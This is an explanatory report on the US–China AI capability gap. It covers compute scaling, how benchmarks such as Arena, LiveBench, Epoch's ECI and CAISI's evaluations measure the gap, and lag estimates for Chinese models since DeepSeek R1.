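# Will US compute scaling reopen a wide AI capability gap with China?

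## What is compared when people speak of a US–China AI gap?

The US–China AI gap is the difference in capability between the best AI models from American companies and the best from Chinese ones. The comparison is mostly between large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which learn to write, reason and code from vast amounts of text. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

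Seven months is a small gap given how much more computing power the US has. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim put American capacity at roughly ten times China's, though the shares in his chart, 77% and 12%, give a ratio closer to six. US export controls officially keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and American companies are now building computing sites that draw as much electricity as a large city. It is unclear whether Chinese models will stay this close once those sites have been put to use.

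People also use "the gap" to mean things other than the difference between the best models. Heim thinks the best-model comparison is the wrong one to worry about and would rather count how many AI "virtual employees" each economy can run. On that count the US is far ahead, whatever the test scores show. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that Chinese policymakers care mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Either comparison may matter more for economic power, but the claim that the US lead had nearly vanished was about the best models, so that comparison comes first here.

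### Compute, training runs and gigawatts

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. To produce a model, chips process text repeatedly in a long calculation called a training run, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's predictions. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to Ngor Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the largest American run of 2025 was Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest Chinese run was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10^25. That is a ratio of about 33. Neither developer published its figure, and Epoch AI marks both estimates as speculative.

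Runs of this size need a cluster, a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one job. Chip counts are a poor way to compare clusters because a new chip can do several times the work of an older one. Clusters are therefore usually compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2023 design) that would supply the same peak performance.

Companies rarely disclose their chip counts, though, which is a large part of why people describe clusters in megawatts and gigawatts, since electricity use is harder to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), analysts can find a big site's cooling equipment in satellite images, check it against building permits and estimate the site's power supply. Power is also one of the main limits on how fast a company can build. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a million American homes.

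**One gigawatt of recent Nvidia hardware comes to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.** This figure is based on Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI credited the site with 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,200 per megawatt. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, gives nearly the same rate.

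The conversion is rough. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, runs on Amazon's own chips and gets only about 800 per megawatt. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to a site's power, so a "gigawatt" in a press release may mean noticeably less than a gigawatt of computing. These are also outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the page, updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

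### Training a model and running it

The final training run of a leading AI model uses only a fraction of its developer's compute, so a gigawatt site does not imply a gigawatt training run. AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute to run trained models for users, according to *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* (Heim and Huang, January 2025). Much of the rest goes to experiments.

A country with far less compute can still produce a competitive model by concentrating that compute on a few training runs, as Chinese companies can. Heim compares this to a firm with one production line, which can still make a flagship product but can't make many products or serve a large market. As a result, fewer Chinese labs can work near the frontier (the most capable models at a given date), each lab can try fewer ideas, and they can serve fewer users.

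Training and running models have also become harder to tell apart. Companies use existing models to write training material for new ones, and newer "reasoning" models learn by attempting a problem many times, with training that reinforces the correct attempts. DeepSeek trained an early version of its reasoning model on 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million written-out solutions, some of them tens of thousands of words long. A shortage of chips for running models therefore also limits training to some extent.

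### Months behind and points behind

People commonly measure the gap between US and Chinese models in two ways. A *lag* is the number of months between the release of a US model and the release of the first Chinese model that matches it on a given measure. A *score gap* is the difference between the best US and best Chinese scores on one test at one date.

The same gap can seem larger when measured in capability points than in months. Epoch AI gives both measures for a related comparison, between the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) and the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

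Score gaps jump when companies release new models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in July 2026 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. American companies then released new models, and by mid-September it was ninth, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Score gaps on different tests also can't be compared directly. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Futurism, has the top US model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and that percentage can't easily be converted into ECI points.

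Lags are steadier and easier to interpret, but they cannot be known until a Chinese model catches up. If an American model appears in January and a Chinese model first matches it in August, the lag is seven months, but in May it would be known only to be at least four. The lag measured for the newest American models is therefore always a lower bound, and a real widening would take time to show up.

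### DeepSeek R1 and what it matched

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 and said its performance was "on par with OpenAI-o1". OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, works through a long chain of steps before it answers and does better the longer it works.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the fairly simple method DeepSeek used to get there. The company began with V3, a general model it had released the month before, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a computer could check. The training rewarded correct final answers and a set format, without grading the reasoning in between. The model began to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself, after further training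 to make it readable and useful for ordinary requests, scored 79.8%.

R1 matched o1, or very nearly, on problems with checkable answers, but not on everything people use these models for. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and that it had improved little on V3 at software engineering. OpenAI also had a better model than o1 by then. It announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, according to Epoch AI's model table, though developers got access only in April 2025.

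Much of the reaction was about cost. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* compares DeepSeek's prices of $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.19 per million of output with OpenAI's $15 and $60 for o1. DeepSeek's prices were about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's, and anyone could also download R1 for free. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at only about $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and that the NASDAQ index fell more than 3% on 27 January. The Hugging Face community post *Anthropic CEO* (2025) puts the one-day fall in Nvidia's value at 17%.

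People in Washington were alarmed by what DeepSeek's R1 seemed to imply about chips. US policy had rested on the belief that nobody could compete at the frontier without massive amounts of the newest hardware, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how R1 strengthened the case of those who doubted it. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* reports that three other Chinese labs claimed at about the same time to match o1 on key tests. By February, according to the Stanford index, R1 had briefly matched the top US model on Arena.

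DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 was less impressive than it looked, because it covered only the final training run and left out staff, failed experiments, data and chips. Heim and Huang add that the company reportedly had a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, although it used only about 2,000 of them to train V3. They also note that the compute needed for a given capability had been falling for years, so a cheaper V3 was roughly what one should have expected. The capability was still real, and they say claims that it was mere propaganda are wrong.

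### Who the developers are

Five US and five Chinese companies developed most of the models in these comparisons. The descriptions of the Chinese companies draw on Luong, ABC News and, for DeepSeek's origins, IBM's *DeepSeek*.

| Developer | Country | Kind of company | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Specialist AI company, maker of ChatGPT; uses sites that others own | GPT, o-series |
| Anthropic | US | Specialist AI company; uses sites that others own | Claude |
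| Google | US | Search and cloud giant with its own AI chips; its lab is Google DeepMind | Gemini |
| Meta | US | Social media giant with its own data centres | Llama and its successors |
| SpaceXAI | US | Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI; owner of the Colossus sites | Grok |
| DeepSeek | China | Research lab that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer | V and R series |
| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud giant | Qwen |
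| Moonshot AI | China | Beijing start-up | Kimi |
| Z.ai | China | Spin-off of Tsinghua University, under US trade restrictions since January 2025 | GLM |
| MiniMax | China | AI company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange | MiniMax M series |

Alibaba is the only very large company among the five Chinese developers, and even it is small by American standards. By Chan's figures, it plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese start-ups are short of money as well as chips, so export controls can't be the only reason they have less compute. Another difference is that most Chinese labs publish their models' parameters, while the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the parameters private.

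### Temporary parity or steady following

Within days of R1's release two readings of it had formed, and people have argued about them since.

On the first reading, near-parity was a temporary result of timing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that January that the field was at a "crossover point" where several companies could temporarily build good reasoning models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as writing that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone scaled up. The idea is that reasoning training was new and still cheap, so a lab with a small budget could catch up early but would fall behind once the leaders spent a hundred times more.

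The hardware data seemed to support him. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI site held 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, far too early for a cluster of that size to have produced it. So R1 had caught up with models from an older and smaller generation of hardware. Chinese companies' data centres were still using chips bought before the US tightened its export rules in October 2023, and Heim and Huang thought the real test would come when those data centres needed replacing. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* similarly argues that the controls had hardly begun to have an effect, because most orders for Nvidia's next chips would not arrive until late 2025. Heim even predicted that China would match American models during 2025, but argued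 that this would be neither permanent nor decisive.

The other reading is that Chinese labs will stay months behind. In April 2026, with more than a year of further releases to judge from, Chan put them "several months or more" behind and noted that they had stayed close despite the controls. He said the likely causes include more efficient methods, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad (which a November 2026 US rule has since restricted) and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He expects controls to slow China in the near term but not stop it. Gerard DiPippo of RAND, quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, warned that nobody should be surprised if China keeps catching up.

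Chan grants that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute were all that mattered, and Heim grants that capable models will spread regardless of export controls. They disagree about how much capability extra compute adds, and how quickly a follower can match it with fewer resources. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", in which a more efficient method lets a small lab reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", in which the same method lets a lab with a huge cluster go further than before. R1 was a striking example of the access effect. Models from gigawatt clusters will test how strong the performance effect is.

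If parity was temporary, lags should lengthen as those models arrive. A wide gap here means a lag that stays at a year or more, with one leading American model after another going unmatched for at least that long. A single long lag would not be enough, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by as little as four months and as much as 14 since 2023. The one-year threshold is a convention, but it is well above the seven-month average, and the lag has not stayed that long at any time since 2023.

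## How is the gap measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Estimates of the US lead over China in 2026 used different units. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), put the lead at 2.7% as of March. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, put it at eight months. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put it at 3% in October. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 18 points.

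These estimates cover mostly the same companies, often with the same or closely related models, and none is simply wrong. They differ partly because they use different units (percentages, points and months), and a gap that looks tiny in one can be substantial in another. They also use different tests. Chinese models do about as well as American ones on well-known maths and science exams, but much worse on some newer tests whose questions are not public.

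### Votes between pairs of answers

Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, which turns its users' votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

The Elo rule, used in chess, converts a rating difference of d points into the stronger player's expected share of wins, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 39-point difference gives 56%, so Claude should win about 56 of 100 votes against the Chinese model. When R1 came within five points of o1 in February 2025, o1's expected share was 50.7%.

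The 2.7% figure means very little because Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, which makes the scale's zero point arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to 8.4%. Neither change would affect any prediction.

Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that the gap "has effectively closed", and Caixin Global repeated the claim in the headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A 56% win rate supports a weaker claim, that the best Chinese model is nearly as good on the kinds of requests people type into Arena. But many of those requests are probably easy enough that both models answer them well, and voters then choose on taste. Arena hardly separates the leading American companies either. OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's,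 which is equivalent to a 53% win rate for Anthropic's.

Companies can also adapt their models to Arena. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argued that companies benefit from testing model variants privately and that extra Arena data improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. It is hard to know whether these advantages raise the scores of Chinese or American models more.

The 39-point gap is more useful when expressed as time. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, so 39 points is roughly five months of progress. This crude calculation assumes steady progress and a stable scale, but it suggests that the "effectively closed" gap is a lag not much shorter than the seven-month average that Epoch AI measures.

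### Scores close to the ceiling

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from LiveBench, which scores models on a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 15% earlier in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in October, which he called a record low. The gap had already hit a record low of 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

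Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a meaningful zero, so it makes some sense to express the gap as a percentage. But the percentage depends on whether one compares points scored or points missed. DeepSeek's model scored about 3% lower than Anthropic's, but if 100 is the maximum, it missed 14% more points (18.9 versus 16.6).

Even the 14% may be too low, because faulty test questions can lower every model's score. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine other widely used tests that found 2% to 42% of questions were invalid, depending on the test. If LiveBench has invalid questions, its true maximum score is below 100 and the leaders are closer to it than they appear.

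A shrinking gap on a test like this could mean that Chinese models are catching up or that the leaders are running out of room to improve on it. Both were probably happening in 2026, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, with the five models above it all within a few points. Only three of the top 15 were Chinese. Lea warned that such rankings shift.

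### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from the problem that a test only distinguishes between models while they are in the middle of its range. If the test is too hard, they all score near zero, and if it is too easy, they all score near the top. Models improve too fast to stay in the middle for long, so no single test can track the gap over several years.

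Epoch AI assumes that each model has one number for its capability and each test has one number for its difficulty, and estimates all of them together. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may never have been run on the same test, but a chain of models with overlapping tests links them. The resulting score is the ECI. According to the web page *LLM Benchmarks*, it draws on 37 tests, though a typical model there has results on only eight.

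The scale of Epoch AI's index is also arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when it adds models and tests, which can shift older scores by a few points.

Individual scores are fairly uncertain. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 144.6 (95% range 141.0 to 147.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later, at 152.0 (148.8 to 157.2). The range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, which includes GPT-5's score. Since 8 ECI points correspond to roughly four months, an error of three or four points changes a model's estimated lag by a month or two.

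CAISI uses a simpler version of the same idea and applies it to individual tasks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from one table of right and wrong answers. For CAISI the models are the students. Its formula is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and p is the chance that the model solves the task. When capability equals difficulty, p is 50%.

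The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the ratio of the first model's odds to the second's is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty δ cancels. A given capability gap therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI converts θ into points, with 200 points tripling the odds. It rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which is a gap of 460 points. On the usual Elo scale that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. (Taking CAISI's "3x" literally gives 12.5, which changes little.)

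If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points.

If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are about 127 to 1, so it solves the task about 99% of the time. The models have the same capabilities as before, but now they are only 9 points apart. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 61% of the time.

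Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, which further narrows the difference between average scores. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a test's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. It would score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 would score about 56%, so the two models would look similar even though GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of success on every task.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

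DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine tests in five fields and concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap was therefore about six months longer on CAISI's tests than on DeepSeek's.

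These are CAISI's results, as the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
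| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined rating | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

On the tests in the lower half of the table, V4 Pro looks like a frontier model. It scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three maths competitions, and it beat Opus 4.6 on those and on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and PhD-level science problems. If these are the tests that count, DeepSeek's claim to be level with Opus 4.6 is quite defensible.

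V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on three other tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges from an Arizona State University platform. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used as held-out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on them.

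One explanation for the pattern is that DeepSeek's training data contained the public questions, or ones very like them. That would inflate its scores on the older tests, and developers everywhere face the same temptation. But contamination isn't needed to explain the maths results, because all four models scored at least 90% on the three competitions, and the arithmetic above shows that a large capability gap nearly disappears at that level. The software tests are a better place to look for contamination, because scores on neither are close to the ceiling. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on the private PortBench. Contamination could produce that difference, but so could differences in the skills the two tests require.

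The combined rating also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It weights the five fields equally, and the tests within each field equally. Cyber and abstract reasoning have only one test each in this table, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while a maths competition counts for a fifteenth. Those two tests and PortBench, which counts for a tenth, are V4 Pro's three worst, and together they carry half the weight. GPT-5.5 leads by 14 points in a plain average of the nine percentages, but by 20 when they are averaged by field, as CAISI does.

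To get the eight-month figure, CAISI put 35 models on one scale using 16 tests and drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. The match with GPT-5 is consistent with that lag. If GPT-5 belongs near 800 on this scale, American models gained something like 460 points in those eight months, so a lag of less than a year can mean a large gap in odds.

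CAISI's findings on cost mostly favoured DeepSeek. It found only one American model of similar quality and price, GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI is part of the government that restricts chip exports to China, and it was judging the best-known product of a Chinese rival. A finding that Chinese models are well behind makes those restrictions look effective. CAISI says it committed to its suite of tests in advance and did not choose them by their results. Even if that is true, the suite could have favored American models from the start, for example because a security agency cares more about hacking than DeepSeek does.

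Other steps CAISI took suggest good faith. It ran V4 Pro on chips it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check that it had set the model up properly. It also published the cost comparison, which is unfavourable to American companies.

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench because CAISI has not released it, though it has promised a description. Any good held-out test has this problem, because its questions must stay secret to keep them out of training data. ARC-AGI-2 is a useful comparison because it belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation rather than the government, and V4 Pro did about as badly on it relative to GPT-5.5 as on PortBench.

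The hacking score is weaker evidence because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated its results on the rest with the same statistical method that produces the final rating. The hacking score carries a fifth of the weight in that rating.

Token limits may also make the comparison unfair. CAISI capped the text each model could process per task at 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and at 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Every model got the same limits and the same generic software for running commands, but equal limits can still hurt a model that needs more text to reach an answer. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons of this kind. It is unclear whether the limits lowered V4 Pro's scores more than GPT-5.5's. The published caps for these agent tests don't obviously explain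 the ARC-AGI-2 result.

Artificial Analysis tested the same pair in the same month, providing an outside check. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 60, V4 Pro at 52, and two other Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54. CAISI had called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so a better one could have existed.

The lag also looks shorter on this index. GPT-5.2 had the top score, 50, when Artificial Analysis released version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. V4 Pro passed 50 in April, less than five months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, though this comparison assumes that the index changed little in between. The lag may be shorter than CAISI's eight months partly because private tests made up only 20% of the Artificial Analysis index until their share was raised in September.

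### An index that changes its tests

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of test scores, and the company replaces the tests with harder ones as models improve. This keeps the index useful for choosing a model today but makes comparisons over time unreliable. When the index moved to version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50 because the tests were harder.

Two more revisions followed in the autumn of 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it was dropping GPQA-Diamond because it was saturated, and that private questions would make up 40% of the index to make it harder to game. Version 5 then introduced a largely new set of nine tests. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and many of its tasks are long projects that a model has to carry out with software tools.

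The gap looked much wider after the tests changed. In July, under the old tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on 27 November. That is a gap of 28%, less than two months after Bloomberg Intelligence reported 3%.

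The move from 3 points to 18 is not a measured widening of the gap, because both the models and the tests changed. Globaia notes that version 5 re-scored only the newest models, so the new index has no history to compare with, and Globaia stopped using it for its chart of the US–China race. Some of the increase is probably a gap that already existed in July but only showed up on harder tests, where the best models have room to score higher.

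Scoring rules can also widen a measured gap. One of the nine tests, GDP.pdf, asks questions about long professional documents and gives credit only if an answer meets every one of about 13 criteria. Suppose one model meets each criterion 95% of the time and another 90%, and that the criteria are independent. The first model passes 51% of tasks and the second 25%, so a 5-point gap in accuracy becomes a 26-point gap in score. Someone who needs an error-free document will care about the 26-point gap, but it isn't comparable with gaps on tests that give partial credit.

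Some features of the new index might count against Chinese models. It is mainly in English, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the answers in its most heavily weighted office-work test. Artificial Analysis uses three graders to limit favouritism towards a model's own family, but none of them is Chinese. How much this matters is unknown, but it would be surprising if it explained most of an 18-point gap.

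Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Like Epoch AI and CAISI, it uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Such scales are the best available for judging whether a gap has widened.

Estimates in months vary less than the percentages. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. That lag is between the five months that Arena implies and CAISI's eight. These figures still depend on which dates are used. For a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o3, the lag is four months longer if measured from o3's announcement rather than from the day developers got access.

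## How far behind have Chinese models been since DeepSeek R1?

On broad measures of capability, Chinese models have mostly been four to nine months behind American ones since R1. On some popular rankings they have come within two or three months, and on tests with secret questions they have sometimes been eight to ten months behind. Chinese labs matched o1, o3 and GPT-5 each less than a year after its public release.

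The figure also depends on whether the gap is measured backward or forward, a distinction the analyst scaling01 (2026) draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier reached the level Chinese models have now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current frontier, which can only be forecast. The table below shows the backward-looking gap.

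Even past lags can't be measured exactly, because two models rarely get the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 is therefore eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5, the last leader it passed, but five months behind if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro. The table counts from the last leader each Chinese model passed, so its lags are on the high side.

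Most of the 2025 entries use Epoch AI's scores, and the 2026 entries also include government tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same statistical method as its DeepSeek V4 Pro report. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3 when scaling01 wrote in July, so scaling01 calculated a provisional one with Epoch AI's method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, which also covers only hacking.

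| Chinese model | Released | US model it matched | Released | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 8 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | Jul 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 11 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 7 | Epoch AI |
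| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 8 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | o3 | Apr 2025 | 9 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 8 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 6 | CAISI |
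| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 4 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 7 | UK AISI, simulated network attack |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 5 | scaling01, provisional ECI |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 2 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | Closed models in general | – | 6–7 | Barry, hacking |

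The Epoch AI rows are calculated from its published scores and release dates. Each one compares a Chinese model with the latest US model it equalled, counting only US models that led the index when they were released. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro are missing because their published comparisons are score gaps, which can't be converted into months.

Two rows in the table need caveats. DeepSeek V3.1's eleven-month gap is based on an ECI score of 138.5, which is lower than that of the R1 update DeepSeek released three months earlier, yet V3.1 did better than that update in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI's range for V3.1 is 135 to 143, so the score may be inaccurate. Kimi K2.5's nine-month gap would shrink to under seven months if counted from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored a fraction of a point higher than o3. It would grow to thirteen months if counted from OpenAI's announcement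 of o3 in December 2024. Thirteen months is the closest any comparison since R1 has come to a wide gap.

### A slow second half of 2025

DeepSeek said R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had released in full only a month earlier. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.3, about three points below o1 but above o1-mini, the smaller model OpenAI had released in September 2024. Alibaba's first Qwen3 model, released in April 2025, scored the same as R1. The first Chinese model to pass o1 on the index was the reasoning version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released in July, seven months after o1.

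That Qwen3 model had also passed the March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after only four months, so Chinese labs appeared to be closing in. Their scores then stalled through December. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September, Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek V3.2 144.6 in December, all within a point of the July model. American scores rose from 147 for o3 to 150 for GPT-5 and 154 for Gemini 3 Pro over roughly the same period. Epoch AI later recalculated V3.2's score as 146.5, which makes the stall look slightly less complete but is still below o3's score.

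CAISI's tests from that autumn gave similar results and showed in much more detail where DeepSeek was weak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best DeepSeek model, V3.1, was furthest behind on software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The scores are less lopsided than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim in the announcement that "American AI dominates" suggests.

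CAISI published them again in December 2025, alongside results for Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Test | Field | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
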